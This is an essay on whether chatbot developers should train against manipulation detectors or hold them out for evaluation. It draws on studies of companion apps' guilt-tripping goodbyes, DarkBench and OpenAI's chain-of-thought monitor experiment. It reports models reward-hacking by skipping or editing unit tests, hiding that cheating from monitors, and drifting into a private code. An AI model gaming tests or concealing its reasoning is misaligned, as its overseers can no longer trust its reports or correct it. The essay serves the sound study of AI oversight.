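# Keeping manipulation detectors for evaluation instead of training against them

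## What manipulation detectors are and how they can be used

A manipulation detector is any procedure that scores a language model, or the text it writes, for manipulation, which here means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. A company that builds chatbots can train a model to improve its scores, or it can keep the detector out of training and use it only to evaluate how the model behaves. One reason to keep it out of training is that a model that has learned to score well may only have learned to manipulate in ways the detector misses, and the company would then have no detector left to reveal this.

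*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, respond when users say goodbye. For example, when a user types that it is time to head out, an app may reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers tested the six most-downloaded companion apps 200 times each. In each test, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked the ones that pressed the user to stay. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. They found no such replies in the sixth, a wellness app named Flourish.

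The replies keep people in the conversation, at least for a minute or so. In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain goodbye from the chatbot and 98 seconds after a hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). The researchers traced the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that enjoyment contributed.

Two people can read 1,200 replies but not all the traffic of a large chatbot, so developers use a second language model, called a model judge, to read it. The judge's prompt contains the exchange and a definition of the tactic, and the judge returns 1 if the tactic is present and 0 if not. A competent judge would return 1 for the plea above. The company can include that result in an evaluation report, or use it as a penalty in training so that the chatbot stops producing such replies, or at least the ones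 the judge detects.

### Manipulation, dark patterns and ordinary persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion, another kind, offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

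A dark pattern is a design or conversational habit that steers users against their own intentions, usually to the provider's benefit. The term comes from web design, where one example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes these interface tricks from dark patterns in a chatbot's conversation, and the companion app's plea is of the second kind. Dark patterns and manipulation overlap but are not the same, because a chatbot could manipulate a user without benefiting its provider.

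People disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by what they require: an incentive to influence people, an intent to do so, covertness, or harm. Each requirement has problems. A chatbot can pick up manipulative habits from novels in its training data even if its training objective doesn't reward them. There is no agreed way to establish intent in a language model. Identifying harm requires judging which changes of mind are bad, since some systems, such as one that orders maths exercises for pupils, are meant to change people's beliefs. Truthfulness doesn't settle the matter either, since someone who wants to keep you off a flight can do it by telling you about real recent crashes. Conversely, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body give a smoker no new information,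 yet they don't clearly count as manipulation.

Whether manipulation must be covert matters for the farewell case. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but points out problems with tying the two so closely. The plea "Please don't leave, I need you!" hides nothing, so it hardly qualifies as manipulation on a strict covertness view. It does qualify under the definition used here, because it plays on the user's manners and gives no reason to stay. Of the people in the experiment who wrote back after that plea, about 54% did so politely and 21% pushed back.

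A detector's accuracy depends on how many of the cases it judges are hard. Akbulut and colleagues built a model judge for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. On clear examples that outside experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a second set, which had many replies flagged by an earlier version of the judge and no obvious negatives, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. The judge's errors surely explain part of that gap, but the experts and lay labellers also hardly agreed with each other. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts and laypeople scored −0.046, and experts and the judge scored 0.15. Replies near the boundary may have no settled correct label for a detector to match.

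### Four kinds of detector

A model judge receives text and instructions. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which gives GPT-4o the role of an annotator looking for unethical chatbot design patterns. The prompt names one pattern, describes it in a sentence, includes the conversation, and requires a 0 or 1 with the judge's reasoning. A developer can redirect the judge to a new tactic by rewriting a sentence, but the scores depend on how that sentence is worded and which model is the judge.

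A trained classifier is usually a smaller model that developers fit to labelled examples. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on RoBERTa-large, a text-reading model much smaller than a chatbot. It slides a window of 128 tokens (roughly, word fragments) across a conversation and scores each stretch from 0 to 1 on eight mechanisms, such as scarcity framing and emotional coercion. A classifier of this kind can process large volumes of text with little compute, and what it detects depends on its labelled examples.

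An activation probe reads a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes words, rather than the text itself. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trains linear probes, which compute little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, to detect persuasion. Probes are appealing because they might detect something that never shows in the wording. In those experiments, however, the probes ran on the activations of a different model from the one that generated the synthetic conversations. They therefore measured how one model represents another's persuasive text, rather than the internal state of the model doing the persuading.

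A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, very often a model judge. It covers only the situations its prompts create. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, are closely related to all these and have a longer experimental record.

All four detectors register attempts at manipulation rather than effects on the user, and the two are only loosely linked. Akbulut and colleagues ran conversations with thousands of participants in which Gemini 3 Pro argued for a position, sometimes with instructions to use manipulative cues and sometimes with only the goal. On public policy topics, the judge found cues in 30.3% of replies with the explicit instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many participants changed their minds or acted on the advice. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with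 less belief change, though the study did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. A low detector score therefore does not show that a model does not interfere with its users' judgement.

### DarkBench

The best-known benchmark in this area is DarkBench, which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, published in March 2025. It covers six categories:

- Brand bias: the chatbot favours its own maker's products.
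- User retention: it fosters a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is.
- Sycophancy: it bends the truth to reinforce what the user already believes.
- Anthropomorphization: it presents itself as a person or as having feelings.
- Harmful generation: it produces dangerous or misleading material on request.
- Sneaking: it shifts the meaning of a text that the user asked it to rephrase or summarise.

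Harmful generation is unlike the other five categories. A chatbot that writes an essay praising starvation diets because the user asked for one has not manipulated that user under the definition used here. An average over all six categories is therefore a poor measure of manipulation.

The authors described each pattern and wrote a handful of prompts meant to provoke it. They gave these to language models as examples, had the models write more, then reviewed the results and reworded some, ending with 660 prompts. In one sneaking prompt, a user asks for a grammatical rephrasing of the claim that traditional news outlets are obsolete. In one user-retention prompt, a user wants a nice person to talk to every day. Fourteen models answered every prompt once, producing 9,240 exchanges. Three judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then labelled each exchange, producing 27,720 judgements.

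To check the judges, three human annotators labelled 1,680 of the exchanges. Overall, the judges agreed with the humans 86% to 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was a respectable 0.70 to 0.75, but it varied widely by category. It was at least 0.90 with every judge for harmful generation and below 0.50 with every judge for brand bias. For sycophancy, it ranged from 0.27 with the Gemini judge to 0.73 with GPT-4o.

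The paper found dark patterns in 48% of exchanges. Sneaking was the most common at 79%, followed by user retention at 77%, and sycophancy was the least common at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average of any model, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B shared the highest, 61%. The newest of these models dates from June 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The researchers also wrote the prompts to draw out dark patterns, so the figures show how often the patterns appear under provocation.

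The judge matters as much as the model. The headline numbers coincide with the GPT-4o judge's labels, and on the same exchanges the Gemini judge arrived at 43% and the Claude judge at 32%:

| Judge | All six categories | Sneaking | User retention | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 49% | 49% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 66% | 73% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 79% | 77% | 13% |

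A rough calculation from the published agreement figures suggests that human annotators found sneaking in a little over half of the replies they checked, whereas GPT-4o flagged it in about three quarters, so the 79% is probably too high. The ordering of the models is more reliable, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes out lowest with every judge. A developer can reasonably use DarkBench to compare two models under one judge, but quoting a single rate as the amount of manipulation in a model is much harder to defend.

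DarkBench would also miss the pleas that companion apps made when users said goodbye, because those came after several exchanges and each DarkBench test consists of one prompt and one reply. Kran and colleagues considered including confirmshaming, the practice of making people feel bad about declining, but left it out partly because they thought chatbots rarely use emotional manipulation of that kind. The companion-app audit found a good deal of it five months later.

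*DarkPatterns-LLM*, from December 2025, tests whether a model recognises manipulation in someone else's text, which is useful to know about a prospective judge. It does not measure whether the model itself manipulates. The benchmark has 401 examples in seven harm categories, each with an instruction, a harmful reply, a safe reply and an expert's explanation. Asif and colleagues showed six models the harmful replies and had them classify each as safe or unsafe and name the harm. The models scored between 71.8 and 89.7 out of 100 on the paper's main index. They did worst on harm to autonomy, the category closest to manipulation proper, with an average accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 84.3% for physical harm. Because the models saw only harmful replies, the test cannot measure how often they would wrongly flag a harmless one.

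### What a reading means

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good outputs it flags. The same back-calculation as before gives the GPT-4o judge on sneaking a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of about one half, measured against human judgments.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random manipulative reply above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

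These error rates connect what a detector reports to what the model does. If a share p of a model's replies are manipulative, the detector will flag

share flagged = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate).

Suppose 10% of replies are manipulative and the detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 8% + 4.5% = 12.5% of replies. This is higher than the true rate, but a developer who knows both detector rates can correct it by calculating (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%.

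Now suppose that training teaches the model to phrase half of its detectable manipulation so that the detector misses it. The true positive rate falls to 40%. The model manipulates as often as before, but the detector now flags 8.5% (4% true positives plus 4.5% false positives). The developer, still correcting with the old error rates, concludes that manipulation has dropped from 10% to about 4.7%. These numbers are invented, but in general a detector's readings are informative only while the error rates behind them hold, and training on the detector is what is most likely to change those rates.

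### From reading a score to training on it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a large part of how developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot. The model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the highly rewarded ones. If a comforting reply earns a reward of 0.9 and a curt one 0.2, the model shifts towards comforting replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that developers train on people's stated preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation.

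Developers often add a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the model's output distribution close to that of a reference model, typically the model before RL. If the model learns to earn full reward by ending every reply with the same flattering line, the penalty cancels part of the gain, because the reference model would almost never write that line. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, whether it moves towards honesty or towards better-hidden manipulation.

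The worry about training on detectors is based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a detector catches guilt appeals more reliably than curiosity hooks. Training a model against it could replace guilt appeals such as "I need you" with curiosity hooks such as "one more thing before you go". The model's score would improve, but experimental evidence suggests that users would stay longer than they did before the training.

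How strongly the law bites depends on optimization pressure, the degree to which a process favours models that score well. The common uses of a detector fall in a rough order, from least pressure to most:

| Use of the detector | What its score changes | Does "evaluation-only" permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it once before release | A report; the model stays as it is | Yes |
| Blocking a release | Whether the model goes out | Yes, for a single decision |
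| Choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) | Which version goes out | Not on a strict reading |
| Filtering training data | What the model learns from | No |
| Helping labellers | Which replies people prefer, and through them the reward | No |
| Serving as a reward | Potentially every update to the model | No |

Uses of a detector differ in how much information can pass from the detector to the model. A yes-or-no decision about release carries at most one bit, and a choice among 16 checkpoints carries at most four. A detector used as the reward for 100,000 sampled replies supplies 100,000 scores, each of which changes the model slightly.

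Even slight selection pressure can make a detector's results misleading. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that each manipulate in exactly 10% of cases, and tests each on 200 conversations with a perfect detector. The scores will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will be about 7% on average. A developer who releases that checkpoint and reports its score understates the problem by almost a third, even though no model has learned to evade the detector. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new conversations would correct this particular error.

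The uses in the middle of the order are harder to rank than a table suggests. Dropping flagged documents from a pile of web text is fairly mild, since the detector never scores the model's own replies. Sampling many replies from the model and training on those the detector passes is close to RL. When labellers see the detector's flags beside each reply, they dilute its influence by overruling it. If they come to trust the flags, the reward mostly reflects the detector's output, even though humans give the ratings.

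A held-out detector, in the strict sense, is one whose scores measure the model without influencing it. A company may read the scores and may refuse to release a model because of them. But if the team responds to a refusal by adjusting the training and testing again until the model passes, the detector becomes a slow form of selection. After forty rounds, it may exert more pressure on the model than a light data filter would. Carroll and colleagues describe the same mechanism in recommender systems, where the outer loop of retraining and tuning might push towards long-term manipulation even if no single training run aims at it.

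Engineers can also carry information from the detector into training. If an engineer learns that a model failed on user retention and then writes training examples about lonely users, the detector has influenced the model even though none of its scores entered the training data. Forbidding this entirely would prevent the company from ever acting on the detector's results, but allowing it freely will make the detector less reliable over time. A workable "evaluation-only" rule has to fall somewhere in between, perhaps by letting engineers know that a problem exists without showing them the individual test cases and flags.

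Some researchers who build manipulation detectors suggest using them in training rather than holding them out for evaluation. Kran and colleagues list using DarkBench to fine-tune dark patterns out of current models as one of their next steps, and Asif and colleagues suggest exploring how their diagnostic signals could guide training. A developer who does either will need another instrument to test whether the training worked.

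## The precedent of chain-of-thought monitors and how far it applies

The best-known case for keeping a detector out of training concerns chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before its answer for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on training models with such a monitor's verdict as part of the reward. They studied cheating on programming tasks, which is very different from manipulating a user, so only some of their conclusions apply to manipulation detectors.

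### OpenAI's experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, started with a monitor that had no influence on the reward. OpenAI was training a reasoning model, related to its o1 and o3-mini, on coding tasks that gave a reward when all the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) passed. The model learned to get the reward without doing the work, either by quitting before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the testing software skip them. Researchers call this reward hacking. The team prompted GPT-4o to look for these hacks, and it caught 60% of them when it saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought.

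For the training experiment, the researchers used a less advanced model and made the tasks easy to cheat on. The model could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits but failed at least one without them. This measure of cheating did not depend on the monitor.

They then compared two training runs. The baseline model earned its reward by passing the tests. The penalised model had to pass the tests without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only the model's chain of thought.

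The baseline model cheated more as training went on and described its cheating openly in its reasoning. In one case it planned a function that "should skip all tests" and then wrote it. Halfway through training, the monitor was catching almost all of its cheating. The penalised model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to near zero. In one example, it reasoned through possible causes of a bug, mentioned only in passing that the test might be "adapted to behavior", and then replaced the test's check with a line that does nothing.

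The damage took time to appear. The researchers also tried the monitor as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions and keeping the first one it accepted. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the filtered baseline with no more cheating, so training against the monitor was a good idea at first. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalised model's accepted solutions rose quickly. It stayed low for the filtered baseline, although by the middle of training the baseline often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 tries. The researchers could see when training against the monitor stopped helping only because they could undo the edits to the tests and check which solutions broke.

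*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) recommends that developers refrain from strong supervision of the chain of thought and treat even light supervision with extreme caution. Developers may therefore have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. They also describe a subtler pressure at OpenAI, where engineers patched the bugs that the monitor flagged. Patching removes the hacks the monitor can detect and leaves the others to be reinforced, though Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of harm from this.

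One objection is that the monitor never read the code. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that argues for using some detectors in training, relays Josh Levy's comment that this made it easiest for the model to keep its reasoning clean and cheat in the code. A monitor that read both might have made honest work the easier option. Baker and colleagues say that hacks this simple were possible only because the monitor looked at the chain of thought alone. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to conceal cheating when doing so is easy, but not how often it is easy.

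### What later experiments found

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a loophole. In Python problems, the model could hardcode the answers to the two tests it had been shown. In hard maths problems, the scorer accepted any negative number. The third task asked for theorems in the formal language Lean, but the scorer checked only that a statement compiled, so a trivial one would pass.

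The researchers added a reward for satisfying a CoT monitor, and then a further reward for reasoning that is informative about the output. For each prompt x, the model makes 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. Attempt i earns

log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns to the output. (The researchers also divide by the output's length and cap the result.) The first part measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second averages over the reasoning from all 16 attempts. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the term is log 4, or about 1.4. If the model writes respectable reasoning and then a hacked answer that would follow just as easily from any of the other attempts, the term is zero. It estimates the mutual information between reasoning and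 output, and it uses neither the monitor's verdict nor any labels of hacking.

| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Hacking rate | Genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Python | Task + monitor | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Python | Task + monitor + information | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Maths | Task only | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| Maths | Task + monitor | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Maths | Task + monitor + information | 94% | 1% | 19% |
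| Lean | Task only | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + information | 51% | 26% | 23% |

On maths and Lean tasks, the monitor became unreliable even when the reward did not depend on its verdict. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then used the loophole anyway. Keeping a detector out of training therefore removes only one of the reasons it can become unreliable.

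The information reward greatly reduces hacking, but the recovery in monitor accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right about 88% of the time on the final Python models and 99% of the time on the final maths models. The share of the remaining hacks that a monitor catches matters more, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a related method. The experiment started with a model that had already learned to evade a CoT monitor on the Python task. It hacked 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. After a separate round of training on the information reward, with no monitor involved and a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, hacking fell to 26.6% and the monitor's detection rate rose to 37.4%, with false positives at 3.9%. Undetected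 hacks therefore fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%, which is a substantial improvement, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks.

The information reward can also favor reasoning that the monitor cannot decode. In a test with simple equations, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for solving the problem while convincing the monitor that the model would fail. In one of five runs with the information reward, the model drifted into reasoning in a private code. That run earned the highest information score, because the score is based on the model's own probabilities, so a private code still counts as informative. The drift also ruined the model's ability to solve the equations, which suggests that models of this size are bad at using private codes.

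*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) proposes that whether training damages the chain of thought depends on how a reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the output. The two conflict when the model can earn the output reward only by writing down something the reasoning reward penalises. In a task that required tracking coin flips, for example, a penalty on length pushed the model into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. Conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor, while the framework predicts no harm from unrelated or aligned ones. By the same logic, penalising thoughts about guilt-tripping would conflict with a reward for keeping users in the conversation, but much less with a reward for answering their questions correctly.

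### The "most forbidden technique"

Two days after OpenAI published its results, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the recommendation into a general rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He describes an AI that produces an output X by some method M, which people can analyse with a technique T, and writes: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." He argues that people need T to find out when the model misbehaves, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it. He reads the rule strictly and counts as pressure any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or any other, including OpenAI's bug patches.

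Mowshowitz's rule does not cover most manipulation detectors. A model judge that reads only a chatbot's replies is analysing the final output (X) and not the method that produced it (M), so the rule lets a developer train on its scores. Reserving such a judge for evaluation needs a broader argument, like the one that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* attributes to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He objects to training against detectors of bad outputs as well, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

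Other researchers think the rule forbids too much. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) argues that all training applies pressure to a proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks the question is empirical and unresolved. Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to have a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the model's activations. If a developer trains on the activations and then sees no more bad behaviour, the model may have only learned to disguise its activations, and the developer has no other detector left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and that if one kind of probe breaks, another may still work.

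Schoen also worried about the burden of proof. He expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, a standard he calls "completely unreasonable and inverted".

The disagreement over training on detectors is narrower than it may seem. Nanda wants research on training with internals but does not claim that developers can do without an independent check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some detectors for training and others for evaluation, chosen so that the two groups do not fail together. On this view, training on a detector is acceptable if a sufficiently different one remains to test the result.

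### Where the analogy holds

CoT monitors and manipulation detectors both measure something that developers struggle to see by other means. Manipulation is, if anything, harder to check independently. Baker and colleagues could undo a model's edits and count the failures, but there is no equivalent test for a conversation, and even human labellers disagree about the difficult replies.

A model can also evade a CoT monitor by leaving its intention out of the reasoning, or a judge of replies by switching to tactics the judge misses. The experiments above show the first kind of concealment but are only indirect evidence for the second.

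### Where it fails

A manipulative reply is itself harmful, whereas a chain of thought is evidence of what the model will do. If training stops a companion app from reasoning about guilt but the app still writes "Please don't leave, I need you!", its users have gained nothing. If training stops the app from writing that sentence, users are at least spared it, whatever the training does to the detector. Training on replies therefore has a direct benefit that training on reasoning lacks, and a developer who keeps every output judge for evaluation gives up that benefit.

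Concealment is probably harder in a reply, too. OpenAI's penalised model could leave its intention out of its reasoning and still act on it in the code, which the monitor did not check. A chatbot manipulates through the reply itself, so it has to find a form of manipulation that works on the user and gets past the judge. Levy's objection suggests that honest behaviour may then be easier to learn. How much easier depends on the judge. One that reads single replies will miss pressure that builds over ten of them, and one that looks for emotional appeals will pass a true but selective list of recent plane crashes.

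Another difference is that OpenAI can leave its models' reasoning unrestricted because it doesn't have to show it to users, but no company could sell a chatbot without training its replies. Human raters and reward models already grade replies, and they presumably mark down some manipulation without labelling it as manipulation. Even a judge kept out of training therefore evaluates a model that was trained to score well with similar judges, so its scores may be somewhat too favourable from the start.

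The greatest difference is in how many detectors a developer can build. Every CoT monitor reads the same text, and Anwar and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them at once. Let Y be the property of interest, such as whether the model cheated, and let I(Y; Z | X) be the information that the chain of thought Z carries about Y beyond what the prompt X already gives. Let δ be the gain in accuracy of the best possible CoT monitor over the best guess from the prompt alone. Then

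0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

If the information is 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), no monitor can gain more than 20 percentage points, and if it is zero, no monitor can gain anything. A model that stops putting its intentions into its reasoning defeats every CoT monitor, including those its developer reserved for evaluation.

Developers have more room to improve output judges than chain-of-thought monitors. The same framework assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. Where manipulation fits that assumption, as a guilt appeal does, the evidence is in the reply by definition, and a judge that misses it has made what Anwar and colleagues call an elicitation error. A stronger model or a better prompt can reduce that error, so a developer can replace a judge that training has made unreliable.

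The assumption does not always fit. Some definitions of manipulation require intent, and under those, two models could write the same sentence and only one of them be manipulating. A judge that sees only the reply cannot tell which. The models' reasoning and activations might help, and the analogy with CoT monitors is strongest for this kind of manipulation.

Even then, the chain of thought may reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, warns that CoT monitoring will miss harms that do not need complex reasoning. Asking someone not to leave, for example, takes almost no reasoning. The jump from 60% to 95% when GPT-4o could read the reasoning was measured on coding tasks, and a manipulation detector may gain much less from reading it.

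### Which parts of the norm transfer

The ban on training against chain-of-thought monitors doesn't extend to judges that read replies. A developer can train against one such judge and keep a different one for evaluation. OpenAI's experiment is a good precedent for this. Its measure of cheating examined outputs and never entered the reward, so it served as a held-out detector. Without it, the researchers would have seen only that the monitor flagged less cheating. A held-out manipulation judge has to do the same job, but it is much harder to be certain that a reply is manipulative than that a model cheated. That uncertainty also makes it risky to copy the light training that helped early in the experiment, because a developer needs a trustworthy measure to know when to stop. The warning about indirect pressure applies in full, since fixing only the manipulation that a judge flags favours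 the kinds it misses.

Activation probes are closer to CoT monitors. A probe reads the model's internal workings, so Mowshowitz's rule forbids training on it, and users gain nothing if the activations change but the replies don't. But a developer can build many probes, including new ones after training has finished. Nanda, whose remarks *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces, expects that a fresh probe would probably still work after training against a frozen one. He is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, which might produce a model that probes in general cannot read. A sensible norm is therefore to keep some probes out of training and to avoid repeatedly refitting the one in use. The CoT results cannot settle whether fresh probes would still work, so that needs to be tested on probes directly.

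Some manipulation detectors read the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues note that Anthropic monitored the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for manipulation, along with deception and harmful intent. The norm against training on chain-of-thought monitors applies unchanged to these detectors, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Other monitors read the same chain of thought, so training out visible plans to manipulate users could also remove evidence of sabotage or deception. A judge whose score enters the reward should therefore receive the reply without the reasoning. This takes some care, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents. It also gives only partial protection, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*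 shows that training on outputs alone can still teach a model to write safe-looking reasoning.

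## Deciding between training on a detector and holding it out

A company can get a model that passes its manipulation detector in two ways. It can penalise flagged replies during training until the model stops producing them, or it can keep the detector out of training, discard any model that fails, and build another. Alignment researcher Matt MacDermott argues that a pass is far stronger evidence when the company got it by discarding models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his argument, which is about tests for misaligned AI in general, but the same arithmetic applies to manipulation.

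### MacDermott's argument

Suppose a company tries different training ideas and produces 1,000 candidate chatbot models. Of these, 100 are sound, meaning they do not manipulate users, and 900 are manipulative. The detector passes 90% of the sound models and fails 90% of the manipulative ones. These rates apply to whole models, each tested over many conversations, so the errors come mostly from kinds of manipulation the detector misses rather than from chance variation in individual replies.

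If the company keeps only the models that pass, it has 90 sound models and 90 manipulative ones. A model picked from these has a 50% chance of being sound, up from 10%. If the company instead trains every candidate to pass, and the training only teaches the manipulative models to manipulate in ways the detector misses, all 1,000 pass but only 100 are sound, so the chance stays at 10%.

| Models the company can choose from | Sound | Manipulative | Chance that one is sound |
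|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those that pass a held-out detector | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Those that pass after training taught concealment | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (share of sound models that pass) / (share of manipulative models that pass).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For the held-out detector it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Once every manipulative model has learned to pass, the ratio is about 1, so a pass is almost no evidence.

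A weak detector is much less useful. If 1% of candidates are sound, and sound models are twice as likely to pass as manipulative ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is sound from 1% to about 2%. Several weak detectors can do better together if they make different mistakes. If six such detectors err independently, their likelihood ratios of 2 multiply to 64, and passing all six raises the chance from 1% to about 39%.

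The 50% figure also assumes that each new model is independent of the earlier ones. With these numbers only 18% of candidates pass, so the company should expect to build five or six models to get one that passes. If the same team builds them all from much the same data, their faults will be related. Suppose manipulation is equally likely to be easy to avoid, so that 19% of the ideas work, or hard to avoid, so that 1% do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being sound. But a model that passes after five failures has about a 38% chance, because the failures are evidence that the problem is hard.

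### The assumption behind it

The 50% follows from the numbers, but the 10% depends on the assumption that, during training, a manipulative model can reach a passing score more easily by concealing its manipulation than by giving it up. MacDermott builds this into his example by making the test easy to circumvent, so every failing model has a close neighbour that is just as misaligned but passes.

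How easily a model can switch to manipulation the detector misses depends on the detector and on what else the company rewards. Suppose a judge flags a companion app's guilt appeals but misses its curiosity hooks. If the company also rewards long conversations, a hook earns more reward than a plain goodbye, so the model learns to evade the judge more easily than it learns to stop manipulating. If the company rewards correct answers instead, a plain goodbye is as easy to learn as a hook. Training against the same judge could therefore either stop the manipulation or only change its form, and the company couldn't tell which from the judge's scores.

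Timing may matter too. A model early in training may lack the skill to find tactics that a judge misses, so a penalty might steer it towards honest habits that later training builds on. In OpenAI's coding experiment, penalising the model's reasoning helped at first but became harmful later.

### When training can still win

MacDermott's comparison assumes that training leaves the share of sound models at 10%. If training raises that share enough, it can be better than holding the detector out, even though it ruins the detector. In his example, holding the detector out gets the company to 50%, so training that makes 60% of candidates sound does better, though the company could not use this detector to confirm it. In the weak-detector case, training only has to exceed 2%. Removing a weak detector from the held-out set is therefore a small loss, but a weak detector is probably also the easiest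 to evade and the least likely to improve the model through training.

Training against a detector can also turn a passing result into evidence of manipulation. Suppose the detector mostly reacts to emotional language. Training could produce manipulative models that write in a flat, factual tone and always pass, while a model that doesn't manipulate sometimes fails for comforting a bereaved user.

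If the company has more than one detector, it can train on some and hold out the others. Suppose it has two, each as good as MacDermott's, with independent errors. If it holds out both, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being sound, but only about one candidate in eleven will pass. If it trains on one, and this raises the share of sound models to 30% but makes that detector worthless, a model that passes the other has a 79% chance of being sound, and about one candidate in three will pass. A company that can make only three or four attempts might reasonably prefer the second plan. These numbers depend heavily on the detectors' errors being independent, and those of real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent.

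### How much training would have to improve the odds

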